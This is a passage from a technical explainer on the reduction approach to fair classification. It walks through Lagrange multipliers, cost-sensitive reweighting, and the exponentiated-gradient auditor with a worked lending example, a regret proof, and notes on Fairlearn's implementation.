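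A simpler method would be to fix the weight on the fairness penalty, add the weighted penalty to the error and train a single classifier. The table shows the results the lender would get.

| Price per unit of gap | Total for h1 | Total for h2 | Learner's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.135 | h1 | b's rate is 30 points higher |
| 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.130 | h1, h2 or any mixture of them | Anything between the other two rows |
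| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.120 | h2 | a's rate is 10 points higher |

If the Lagrange multiplier is too small, the learner ignores the constraint. If it is too large, the learner overcorrects and favors group a, and its error is higher than that of the fair mixture. At the correct value, the fair mixture is only one of many equally good answers, and a learning algorithm that returns one classifier will return h1 or h2.

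Penalizing the size of the gap, whichever group it favors, doesn't help a lender limited to one classifier. The lender would choose h1 at penalty weights below 0.2, choose h2 at weights from 0.2 to 2.1, and refuse everyone at higher weights. Averaging these penalties doesn't find the fair mixture either, because the gaps of its two classifiers average 15 points in size even though the mixture itself has no gap. A multiplier avoids this problem by keeping the sign of each violation, so opposite violations can cancel.

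Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing happens in a small problem with no randomization. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. When the Lagrange multiplier is below 1, the answer is x = π/2, which violates the limit. When it is above 1, the answer is x = 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x is as large as possible. The two tie when the multiplier is exactly 1, and no multiplier produces the correct answer, which lies between them.

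Even where a suitable multiplier exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In one experiment, which reproduces an earlier result, the goal was a neural network with half of its parameters set to zero. Searching for the right fixed multiplier took seven full training runs. Methods that adjust the multiplier during training can reach that goal in one run.

A penalty is also harder to interpret than a constraint. If h2's error were 16% instead of 14%, the break-even penalty would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, but the meaning of "equal selection rates" would not change. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, report that practitioners find constraints easier to specify for this reason, especially when they have several goals whose penalties would interact. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints help with accountability, because changing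 a stated limit is visible, while relaxing a fairness requirement by lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that fixed penalties may suit goals that are only preferences, and that meeting a constraint on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data.

### Where the game and its names come from

The idea of treating constrained optimization as a game predates its use in fairness. The version behind the reduction comes from Freund and Schapire's *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), which studies a "learner" that repeatedly plays the same game against an "environment". The learner shifts weight away from choices that have done badly, and the environment always picks the reply that is worst for the learner. Freund and Schapire showed that the players' average plays approach a solution of the game, which also gave them a short proof of von Neumann's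 minimax theorem.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this scheme to fair classification with the roles reversed. Their λ-player adjusts the Lagrange multipliers gradually, and their Q-player chooses the classifier that is the best response each round. The names "Learner" and "Auditor" come from Kearns and colleagues, who described the algorithm in the 2017 workshop version as solving the same game. Boubekraoui and colleagues, among others, later used these names for the 2018 algorithm as well.

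### Auditors outside the training algorithm

The auditor in this game is a few lines of code that turn measured fairness violations into penalty weights. Kearns and colleagues also use "auditing" for a separate task, in which an algorithm checks a fixed classifier and either passes it or identifies a group that the classifier treats unfairly. That check needs only people's protected attributes, true labels and decisions, so an outsider could run it without seeing, for example, the consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought.

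Regulators use "audit" in another sense. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) sets out the required calculations. The audit must report an "impact ratio" for each race, ethnicity and sex category, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. If the lender's classifiers were hiring tools, the less selected group's ratio would be 0.40 under h1, 0.76 under h2 and 1 under the fair mixture.

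A developer couldn't satisfy this law by pointing to the auditor in its training code. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) explains that an independent auditor can't be anyone involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. The training auditor also publishes nothing, and the penalties it sets have no legal force. But it responds to every violation it measures, which a legal regime may fail to do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

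## The learner's move: a cost-sensitive classification problem

Once the auditor has set the multipliers, the learner has to find the mixture of classifiers Q with the lowest Lagrangian. Some single classifier always does at least as well as any mixture, because a mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its members' Lagrangians, weighted by how often each is used, and an average can't be lower than its lowest part. For example, with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of selection gap, h2 has a lower Lagrangian than h1 for the lender, and every mixture of the two falls in between, so h2 alone is the better choice.

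The lender could find that reply by computing three totals. A family such as linear rules or decision trees has far too many members to compute a total for each, so the learner needs a search algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the search to cost-sensitive classification, in which each training example has one cost for predicting 0 and another for predicting 1. The algorithm returns the classifier whose predictions have the lowest total cost, so one call to it produces the learner's reply.

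### Deriving the costs

The error rate in the Lagrangian is already an average over everyone in the training data, but a moment μ_j averages only over the people in its event ℰ_j. If p_j is the share of training examples in that event, the moment becomes an average over everyone once we count people outside the event as zero and divide by p_j:

μ_j(h) = (1/p_j) × average of g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) · 1{ℰ_j}

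With this substitution the whole Lagrangian is one average, and each person's term depends only on the prediction for that person. The two possible values of the term are the two costs:

C0 = 1{Y ≠ 0} + Σ (M_kj λ_k / p_j) g_j(X, A, Y, 0) · 1{ℰ_j}

C1 = 1{Y ≠ 1} + Σ (M_kj λ_k / p_j) g_j(X, A, Y, 1) · 1{ℰ_j}

The sums run over all constraints k and moments j. The first part of each cost is the usual misclassification cost of 1 for a mistake. The limits c_k do not appear in the costs because they add the same amount to the Lagrangian of every classifier. Under predictive parity, which the general form excludes, one person's cost would depend on the predictions for everyone else.

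Under demographic parity, g_j is the prediction itself, so predicting 0 adds nothing to any moment and C0 is just 1 for people who repaid and 0 for people who defaulted. Predicting 1 raises the selection rate of the person's group and also the pooled rate. Let λ_a be the multiplier on "group a's rate is no higher than the pooled rate" minus the multiplier on "group a's rate is no lower". Then

C1 = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_A/p_A − Σ λ_a,

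where λ_A and p_A belong to the person's own group and the sum covers all groups.

Dividing by a group's share converts a change in that group's rate into the same unit as a mistake. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past applicants, 400 of them in group a. One wrong decision adds 1/1,000 to the error. One more approval in group a adds 1/400 to that group's rate, which is 2.5 times as much because the group's share is 0.4 and 1/0.4 is 2.5. If a group made up 1% of applicants, one approval would change its rate by 100 times as much as one mistake changes the error.

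At the lender's equilibrium, the multiplier is 1/6 on the constraint that group a's rate be no lower than the pooled rate, and zero on the others. So λ_a is −1/6, λ_b is 0, and the cost of predicting 1 changes by

- −(1/6)/0.4 + 1/6 = −0.25 in group a
- 0 + 1/6 = 0.167 in group b.

Approving someone from group a shrinks the violation by raising that group's rate, but it also raises the pooled rate, which undoes part of the gain. Approving someone from group b increases the violation because it only raises the pooled rate. In effect, each approval in a subtracts a quarter of a mistake from the lender's total, and each approval in b adds a sixth of a mistake.

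The two adjustments cancel when weighted by group share: 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 0.167 = 0. A rule that approves everyone has no disparity, so its net adjustment must be zero. The costs also reproduce the totals from the lender's game. Since h1 approves 20% of a and 50% of b, the adjustments add 0.03 to its error of 0.10. For h2, they subtract 0.01 from an error of 0.14. Both classifiers total 0.13, as they should at equilibrium.

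*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) uses the reduction for equalized odds but compares each group with one reference group instead of the pooled rate. For the lender's selection rates, this amounts to putting the multiplier of 0.1 on the gap between the groups, which gives adjustments of −0.1/0.4 and 0.1/0.6, the same as before.

For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the label as well as the group:

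C1 = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_(A,Y)/p_(A,Y) − Σ λ_(a,Y)/p_Y

Here p_(A,Y) is the share of examples with the person's group and label, and p_Y is the share with that label in any group. Suppose the auditor of the bank with 320 customers puts a multiplier of 0.1 on the constraint that Green's true positive rate be no lower than the pooled one. Of the 320 customers, 60 are Green and repaid, a share of 0.1875, and half of all customers repaid. The cost of predicting 1 for a Green customer who repaid changes by −0.1/0.1875 + 0.1/0.5 = −0.333. For a Blue customer who repaid, it rises by 0.2. The costs for defaulters stay the same, because true positive rates only include customers who repaid.

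### From costs to weights and labels

Few learning algorithms accept two costs per example, but many accept a weight, which multiplies the penalty for getting that example wrong. The conversion uses the fact that only the difference between the two costs matters. Agarwal and colleagues give each example the label with the lower cost, and a weight equal to the size of the difference:

W = |C0 − C1|, with label 1 if C0 ≥ C1 and label 0 otherwise.

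At the lender's equilibrium, an applicant in group a who repaid has C0 = 1 and C1 = −0.25, which gives label 1 and a weight of 1.25. An applicant in group a who defaulted has C0 = 0 and C1 = 0.75, which gives label 0 and a weight of 0.75. The learner therefore puts more weight on approving creditworthy people in group a than on refusing uncreditworthy ones. In group b the order is reversed, with weights of 0.83 for people who repaid and 1.17 for people who defaulted.

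The table shows the label and, in brackets, the weight of each kind of applicant as the multiplier on group a's constraint rises.

| Multiplier | a, repaid | a, defaulted | b, repaid | b, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) |
| 1/6 | 1 (1.25) | 0 (0.75) | 1 (0.83) | 0 (1.17) |
| 1 | 1 (2.5) | 1 (0.5) | either (0) | 0 (2) |
| 2 | 1 (4) | 1 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |

An adjustment larger than 1 outweighs the cost of a mistake and flips the label. At a multiplier of 1, the adjustment lowers the cost of approving anyone in group a by 1.5. Approving a defaulter then costs 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while refusing them costs 0, so the defaulter enters the training data as a positive example. At a multiplier of 2, every label in a is 1 and every label in b is 0. Whether someone repaid then affects only the weight of their example, and the learner mostly learns to tell the two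 groups apart.

Labels can flip even when the auditor has not overshot. At the bank, the payment record is the only feature, so the only way to give both groups the same true positive rate is to approve strong and weak records equally often, which gives an error of 50%. The multiplier that supports this solution is 1. At that value, approving a Blue customer who repaid costs 2 and refusing the same customer costs 1, so all 100 creditworthy Blue customers are labeled 0.

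*Fair Regression*, by Agarwal and colleagues, replaces the pair of costs with one signed number, C1 minus C0. The Fairlearn software does much the same, computing "signed weights" from C0 and C1 before each call to the learner.

### What a reduction buys

Machine learning researchers use reductions to build algorithms, whereas complexity theorists mostly use them to prove that problems are hard. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer et al., 2015), a survey that shares two authors with the 2018 fairness paper, defines a learning reduction as a procedure that turns complex examples into simpler ones, runs a suitable learning algorithm on those, and converts its predictions into answers to the original problem. The standard example sorts items into k classes by training k yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. If those classifiers have an average error rate of ε, the combined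 classifier has an error rate of at most (k − 1)ε.

That kind of guarantee is useless when the simpler problems are so noisy that no classifier does well on them. The fairness reduction instead assumes an optimization oracle, a learning algorithm that returns the best predictor in a limited family for any data it receives, even if that predictor is poor.

The practical benefit is that the fairness code stays separate from the learning algorithm. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, the base algorithm needs fit and predict methods and must accept example weights. Fairness requirements affect it only through the weights and labels, so a bank can switch from demographic parity to equalized odds by changing the formula for the costs and keep the same learning algorithm. It can also replace logistic regression with boosted trees without changing the fairness code.

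The learning algorithm doesn't even have to accept weights. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (2009) uses a reduction called *Costing*, which replaces weights with rejection sampling and keeps each example with probability proportional to its weight. At the lender's equilibrium, it could keep all the applicants in group a who repaid, 60% of those in a who defaulted, 67% of those in b who repaid and 93% of those in b who defaulted. Another option is to train a regression model to predict the cost of each choice, then pick the choice with the lower predicted cost. *Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction* (2013) describes this as a practical substitute where exact methods are intractable.

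Beygelzimer and colleagues also worry that a reduction may create problems that the base algorithm can't solve well. For example, if three classes sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a single cut-off can't separate class 2 from the other two, although the original problem is easy. They add that reductions whose later problems depend on earlier answers are generally undesirable, because they are harder to run in parallel and errors can compound. The fairness reduction is of this type, since the auditor's next multipliers depend on the learner's last classifier. It can also flip labels so that two applicants with identical features but different groups have opposite labels, and a classifier without access to the group must get one of them wrong.

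### What stands in for the oracle

Exact learning becomes hard when no classifier fits the data perfectly. Linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the sum with a cut-off. Standard methods quickly find a perfect linear classifier if one exists, but if none exists, finding the one with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that finding a linear classifier that is right 51% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss, is NP-hard even when a very simple rule is right 99% of the time. That rule only checks whether several yes-or-no conditions all hold.

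A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for tens of thousands of others, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Whether such algorithms exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026 (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that no such algorithms exist at 96%. The hardness results concern the worst possible data, and the NP-hardness proofs apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier (*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, 2015). For algorithms free to return something else, the evidence of hardness rests on other unproved assumptions.

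Exact algorithms exist for small problems. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives one whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples and D features. With 1,000 examples, it takes about a billion steps for two features and about 10^33 for ten.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore used ordinary weighted learners in their experiments, namely logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add many small trees together. Logistic regression replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth loss that grows as an example falls further on the wrong side of the cut-off. A few extreme applicants can then pull the rule away from the lowest-cost one, and larger weights strengthen this effect. As a result, the learner returns a good classifier instead of the best one, which also weakens the guarantees on the final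 mixture.

How much worse the reply gets depends on the data. Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, cite a contrived case in which the best linear classifier has error OPT and the one with the lowest logistic loss has error 1 − OPT, so when OPT is small, almost all of its predictions are wrong. They also constructed a much more regular distribution on which logistic regression's error is at least √OPT/(60π). This bound exceeds OPT only when the best classifier is wrong less than about 0.003% of the time, so it shows how fast the error can grow with OPT but is of little use for typical lending data. On regular distributions whose density also varies smoothly with direction, logistic regression comes within a constant or logarithmic factor of the best error.

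In the bank example, the substitution does no harm. With one yes-or-no feature, logistic regression can exactly match the weighted share of positive labels among strong records and among weak ones, and approving wherever that share exceeds one half minimizes the weighted error. Problems arise when the model family is too rigid to match those shares.

Very flexible models have the opposite problem. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights favoring one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded as the networks learned to classify every training image correctly. After 1,000 passes through the data, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on an average test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed about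 as often, at 78%. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect, but randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout) did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of it.

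A network that gets every training example right has a weighted error of zero whatever the weights are, so changing them creates no trade-off. If the lender trained such a network, it would approve exactly the past applicants who repaid, 24% of group a and 42.3% of group b. Raising the multiplier would change nothing until it passed 2/3, when the labels of defaulters in group a would flip. The network could then fit the new labels and approve all of group a. An exact oracle would produce the same jump, because the cause is a model family flexible enough to memorize its data. Under equalized odds, the auditor would leave every multiplier at zero, because a network with no mistakes on the training data has equal error rates there. This would happen even if the network's mistakes on new applicants fell mostly on one group.

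## The auditor's move: exponentiated gradient

If the auditor gave its best response every round, putting its whole budget on the constraint that the last classifier violated most, the lender example would never settle on a fair result. With a budget of B = 1, the auditor responds to h1 by penalizing group a's low selection rate, and the learner switches to h2. The auditor then penalizes group a's high selection rate, and the learner switches back. The two classifiers alternate forever. Their average is a 50–50 mixture that selects group b 10 percentage points more often than group a, while the fair mixture uses h1 a quarter of the time.

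Agarwal and colleagues instead have the auditor update its multipliers gradually with exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by the exponential of its recent payoff and then rescales the weights. Kivinen and Warmuth published this rule in 1997 for training linear predictors. In this game it is the same as Hedge, an algorithm by Freund and Schapire.

### The algorithm line by line

The user supplies the budget B, a learning rate η and a target accuracy ν. The auditor keeps a score θ_k for each of the K constraints, starting at zero. Each round t has five steps.

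1. The auditor turns the scores into multipliers: λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)), where the sum runs over all the constraints.
2. The learner replies with the classifier h_t that has the lowest Lagrangian at these multipliers.
3. The algorithm updates two averages. Q̂ is the mixture that gives equal weight to every reply so far, counting a classifier twice if the learner returned it twice. λ̂ is the average of the multipliers so far.
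4. The algorithm works out how much the auditor could gain by changing λ̂ while Q̂ stays fixed, and how much the learner could gain by changing Q̂ while λ̂ stays fixed. The larger gain is ν_t. If ν_t is at most ν, the algorithm returns Q̂ and λ̂ and stops.
5. Otherwise, the auditor adds η times h_t's violation of each constraint to that constraint's score: θ_k ← θ_k + η(γ_k(h_t) − c_k).

Adding to the score θ_k multiplies exp(θ_k), which gives the rule its name. A constraint that h_t violates gains weight relative to the others, and one that h_t satisfies with slack loses weight.

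The 1 in the denominator of step 1 is the weight of an extra option, "no violation", whose score is always zero. When the learner's classifiers are well within every limit, all the other scores can fall together and the multipliers shrink towards zero. Without the extra option, the multipliers would always add up to B, and the auditor would have to penalize something even then.

Step 4 needs a second call to the learner because computing the learner's best gain requires its best reply to λ̂. Computing the auditor's best gain takes only arithmetic.

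### The lender's game, round by round

Suppose the lender sets B = 1 and η = 2 and demands exact parity. In round 1, every score is zero, so each of the four constraints gets a multiplier of 1/5, and the remaining 1/5 of B is unassigned. The constraints come in opposing pairs ("no higher than the pooled rate" and "no lower"), so equal multipliers cancel. The penalty per unit of selection gap is therefore zero, and the learner plays h1, the most accurate classifier.

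Classifier h1 violates the four constraints by −0.18, 0.18, 0.12 and −0.12. Multiplied by the learning rate, these become the new scores: −0.36, 0.36, 0.24 and −0.24. The multipliers in round 2 are then 0.134, 0.276, 0.245 and 0.152, and the price per unit of gap is

0.6 × (0.276 − 0.134) + 0.4 × (0.245 − 0.152) = 0.122.

With this multiplier, h1 has a total of 0.137 and h2 has 0.128, so the learner plays h2. The auditor then lowers the multiplier to 0.082, below the value of 0.1 at which the two totals are equal, and the learner returns to h1.

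| Round | Price per unit of gap | Learner's reply | Share of h1 so far | Selection gap of the mixture | ν_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | h1 | 100% | 30 points | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.122 | h2 | 50% | 10 points | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.082 | h1 | 67% | 16.7 points | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.197 | h2 | 50% | 10 points | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.161 | h2 | 40% | 6 points | 0.029 |
| 6 | 0.122 | h2 | 33% | 3.3 points | 0.016 |
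| 7 | 0.082 | h1 | 43% | 7.1 points | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.122 | h2 | 30% | 2 points | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.197 | h2 | 26% | 0.4 points | 0.0041 |

From round 3 onwards, the learner repeatedly plays h1 once and then h2 three times. Each use of h1 adds 30 points to the running total of selection gaps and each use of h2 subtracts 10, so three uses of h2 cancel one of h1. The mixture therefore approaches the fair mixture of 25% h1 and 75% h2. A lender with a target of ν = 0.01 would stop at round 10, with an error of 12.8% and a selection gap of 2 points.

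If the lender set a much stricter target, the algorithm would never stop at this learning rate. The multiplier keeps jumping between 0.082 and 0.197, and its average tends to 0.141 instead of its equilibrium value of 0.1, so the learner could always gain about 0.004 by playing h2 alone. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller and brings the average closer to 0.1, but the early phase then takes more rounds.

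### Why the average settles when the rounds do not

After t rounds, the score θ_k equals η times the sum of the violations of constraint k so far. The violation of the mixture Q̂ is the average of those violations, so it equals θ_k/(ηt). If the scores stay within fixed limits, the mixture's violation must shrink at least in proportion to 1/t, even if every classifier in it remains unfair.

The learner's replies keep the scores within limits. When a score rises, its multiplier rises until the learner picks a classifier that lowers the score. In the lender's game, the running total of selection gaps never exceeds 50 points, so after 100 rounds the average gap is at most half a point.

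Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) illustrates the same behavior with a game in which one player picks x to minimize (x − 5)(y − 5) and the other picks y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 5. If both players adjust their choices by small steps, the averages of their choices converge to the solution, but the choices themselves never do. Such cycling is common in zero-sum games, so there is no special reason to prefer the classifier from the last round. The lender's last classifier is always h1 or h2, neither of which is fair.

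Convergence of the average also depends on playing the same game each time. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that the average can fail to converge when the payoffs vary periodically, even if the equilibrium stays the same. The reduction avoids this problem because it uses the same training data and constraints in every round.

### The proof

The proof first bounds the auditor's regret, which is how much less the auditor earned over all the rounds than it would have with the best fixed multipliers in hindsight. In round t the auditor earns e_t = Σ λ_(t,k) r_(t,k), where r_(t,k) is the amount by which h_t violates constraint k. The largest size any violation can have is ρ.

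Agarwal and colleagues take the regret bound from earlier work on exponentiated gradient, but a short argument gives the same result. Let W be the denominator in step 1, 1 + Σ exp(θ_j). It starts at K + 1, because every score starts at zero. Each round multiplies each term exp(θ_k) by exp(η r_(t,k)) and leaves the 1 alone. So W grows by a weighted average of these factors, and the weights are the shares of the budget that the auditor put on each option. If ηρ is at most 1, the inequalities exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x² and 1 + x ≤ exp(x) show that one round multiplies W by at most exp(η e_t/B + η²ρ²). After T rounds,

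ln W ≤ ln(K + 1) + (η/B) Σ e_t + η²ρ²T.

W is also at least as large as each of its own terms, so ln W ≥ θ_k = η Σ r_(t,k) for every constraint k. Putting the two together and multiplying by B/η gives

B Σ r_(t,k) ≤ Σ e_t + B ln(K + 1)/η + ηρ²BT.

The left side is what the auditor would have earned by putting its whole budget on constraint k in every round. The same bound covers spending nothing, because W is never less than 1, and it covers any fixed split of the budget, because a split earns a weighted average of these amounts. The auditor's regret is therefore at most

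R = B ln(K + 1)/η + ηρ²BT.

The learner needs no such bound. It sees the multipliers before it replies, so no fixed mixture could have done better over the same rounds.

The next step shows that the auditor can gain little by abandoning λ̂. For any fixed multipliers λ within the budget,

L(Q̂, λ) = average of L(h_t, λ)
≤ average of L(h_t, λ_t) + R/T
≤ average of L(Q̂, λ_t) + R/T
= L(Q̂, λ̂) + R/T.

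The two equalities hold because L is linear in each player's choice. The first inequality is the regret bound. The second holds because h_t was the best reply to λ_t, so L(Q̂, λ_t) can't be lower than L(h_t, λ_t).

The learner can gain equally little by abandoning Q̂. For any mixture Q,

L(Q, λ̂) = average of L(Q, λ_t)
≥ average of L(h_t, λ_t)
≥ average of L(h_t, λ̂) − R/T
= L(Q̂, λ̂) − R/T.

Neither player can gain more than R/T, so the pair of averages is an approximate saddle point. This is Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper. After t rounds,

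ν_t ≤ B ln(K + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B.

The first term falls as the rounds go on, and the second depends only on the learning rate. For the lender, η = 2, so the second term is 2 × 0.18² × 1 = 0.065. The gain remaining in the lender's game was 0.004, well within that limit.

The proof assumes that the learner always finds its best reply, but logistic regression and other practical learners may not. Boubekraoui and colleagues allow each reply to exceed the lowest Lagrangian value by up to τ, and show that this adds τ to the final bound, which more rounds can't remove. The stopping test may not detect this error either, because it uses the same learner to compute the best reply to λ̂. If the learner misses a better classifier, the measured ν_t is too low.

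### Twenty-six million rounds

To guarantee a given ν, Agarwal and colleagues set η = ν/(2ρ²B), which makes the second term of the bound equal to ν/2. The first term falls to ν/2 after

4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds.

Under demographic parity, two rates can differ by at most 1 and the tolerance is at most 1, so ρ is at most 2. Two groups give four constraints. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the count is 16 × 100 × ln 5 / 0.0001, or about 26 million rounds. If each classifier took one second to fit, that would take about ten months. Equalized odds has eight constraints for two groups and needs up to 35 million rounds.

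Halving ν or doubling B quadruples the count, so high precision and strict fairness are both expensive in this bound.

But 26 million is an upper limit that covers the worst data and the worst family of classifiers. It is also high partly because the constants are loose. Orabona's version of the regret bound has a second term half as large, which would halve the count. The lender's classifiers never violate a constraint by more than 0.18, and setting ρ to 0.18 instead of 2 reduces 26 million to about 209,000. Also setting B = 1 reduces it to about 2,100.

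The rest of the excess comes from the proof's assumption that the auditor's payoffs are as unhelpful as possible. At the theorem's learning rate for B = 1, about 0.15, the lender's game would reach ν = 0.01 in about 160 rounds. At η = 2 it took 10, although the theorem can't guarantee a ν below 0.065 at that rate. A user doesn't have to rely on the worst-case count, because the stopping test measures ν_t in every round.

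### The logarithm and plain gradient ascent

The bound grows slowly with the number of constraints. Going from two groups to 100 raises the number of demographic parity constraints from 4 to 200, but multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by only 3.3.

The logarithm comes from starting with equal weights. The constraint that ends up mattering most starts with a share of 1/(K + 1), and repeated multiplication can raise that share to nearly 1 in a number of steps proportional to ln(K + 1). The blog post *Exponentiated Gradient* describes the same term as a distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the starting weights and the comparison weights. When the starting weights are equal across n options, this distance is at most ln n.

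A simpler auditor could use gradient ascent. It would add η times each violation directly to the corresponding multiplier, then move the multipliers to the nearest point that is nonnegative and within the budget. Gradient ascent also has low regret, so the same proof works, but its regret bound depends on the square root of the sum of the squared violations, whereas exponentiated gradient's depends on the largest single violation. If d violations all have the same size, the first measure is √d times the second.

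With 1,000 options and equal violations, Orabona's bounds for the two methods differ by a factor of about 17. The number of rounds grows with the square of that factor, so gradient ascent would need about 290 times as many. If only one constraint is violated at a time, the two measures are equal and gradient ascent has the slightly better bound. For a lender with two groups and four constraints, the choice of method matters much less than the size of B.

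### How Fairlearn manages with 50 rounds

According to its documentation, Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient class runs for at most 50 rounds by default, and eps, the setting that determines the budget, defaults to 0.01. An earlier version of the source code, *exponentiated_gradient.py*, sets B = 1/eps, so the default budget is 100. With that budget, two groups, and ν = 0.01, the theorem's worst case would be about 2.6 billion rounds.

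The class starts with a much larger learning rate than the theorem prescribes. It divides an initial setting (2 by default) by B, which gives η = 0.02 when B = 100. Dividing by B keeps the first changes in the multipliers about the same size for any B. With these values and exact parity, the learner would play h1 and h2 in the same order as in the table. The code then checks at widening intervals whether the smallest ν_t so far has improved enough since the last check, and reduces the learning rate if it hasn't.

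From the second round on, the class also solves a linear program to find the mixture of the classifiers found so far that has the lowest penalized error, along with the matching multipliers. The program is small because it involves at most a few dozen classifiers, and it uses their errors and violations without retraining them. The class measures ν_t for this solution and for the ordinary averages, and keeps whichever is closer to a saddle point.

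For the lender, this shortcut finds the fair mixture much sooner than ordinary averaging. By round 50, the ordinary average is a mixture with 26% h1 and a disparity of only 0.24 points. But the auditor could still put its whole budget of 100 on that small violation, so ν_t is 0.24, and at a fixed learning rate ν_t would take about 1,200 rounds to reach 0.01. The linear program has both classifiers by round 2 and returns the fair mixture exactly. But it can only reweight classifiers the learner has already found, so with a larger family, the auditor's changing multipliers are still needed to lead the learner to new ones.

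If the user doesn't choose ν, the class sets it in proportion to the standard error of the first classifier's error rate. With 10,000 training examples and an error rate of 10%, for instance, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. There is little reason to solve the game much more precisely than we can estimate the error rate from the data.

A run that reaches the limit without meeting ν still returns its best mixture and records in best_gap how far that mixture is from a saddle point. According to the documentation, the mixture's error is within twice best_gap of the lowest error the constraint allows. This guarantee applies to the training data and assumes that the learner's replies are exact. In an example notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, the run took 29 calls to the learner, and the resulting classifier was 83.4% accurate on test data. Convergence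 can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and the tolerance, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page.

Before version 0.5.0, the setting eps determined both the tolerance for disparity and the budget, which is the inverse of eps. Since then it has determined only the budget, and the user specifies the tolerance in the object that defines the fairness constraint. A lender that wants to allow a disparity of 5 points should therefore change the constraint. Raising eps to 0.05 would cut the budget to 20, which weakens the penalty for exceeding the constraint's existing tolerance. Fairlearn's v0.14.0 release notes list no further changes to the class.

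The finished model is a randomized classifier, so the same applicant can get a different prediction on a second call unless the user fixes the random seed.

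## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

Agarwal and colleagues write that the reduction is guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. A real run can miss that target for three reasons. The algorithm estimates error and selection rates from a finite sample of people. It caps the auditor's multipliers at B, which limits the penalty for unfairness. It also stops once neither player could gain more than ν by changing strategy. More computation reduces the shortfalls from the cap and from early stopping, but only more data reduces the sampling error.

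### Two bounds on the training data

Let V be the largest constraint violation of the returned mixture Q̂ on the training data, or zero if it has none. Let Q be any mixture that satisfies every constraint there. The learner could gain at most ν by switching from Q̂ to Q, so

L(Q̂, λ̂) ≤ L(Q, λ̂) + ν ≤ err(Q) + ν.

The second step holds because Q has no positive violation for the multipliers to penalize. The auditor could also gain at most ν by moving its whole budget to the worst violation, which would make the Lagrangian err(Q̂) + BV. Therefore

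L(Q̂, λ̂) ≥ err(Q̂) + BV − ν.

Together, the two lines give

err(Q̂) + BV ≤ err(Q) + 2ν.

Since BV is never negative, the error of Q̂ is at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture. Since err(Q) can't exceed err(Q̂) by more than 1, the violation V is at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

In the lender's game with B = 1, the run that stopped at ν = 0.01 returned a mixture with an error of 12.8%. That is slightly lower than the fair mixture's 13% because the returned mixture still had a disparity of 1.2 points. The bound on the violation is 102 points, which rules out nothing. With B = 100, it would be about 1 point. The bound is loose because it allows for unfairness that cuts the error by 100 points. The lender's error can fall only 3 points, from 13% to 10%, and using 3 points instead of 100 gives a bound of 5 points even with B = 1.

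### From the training data to new applicants

If the lender had picked one classifier before seeing any data, the classifier's selection rate in a large sample would be close to its true rate. But the learner searches a family of classifiers for ones that do well on the training data, and a large family contains some that do well on that data by luck.

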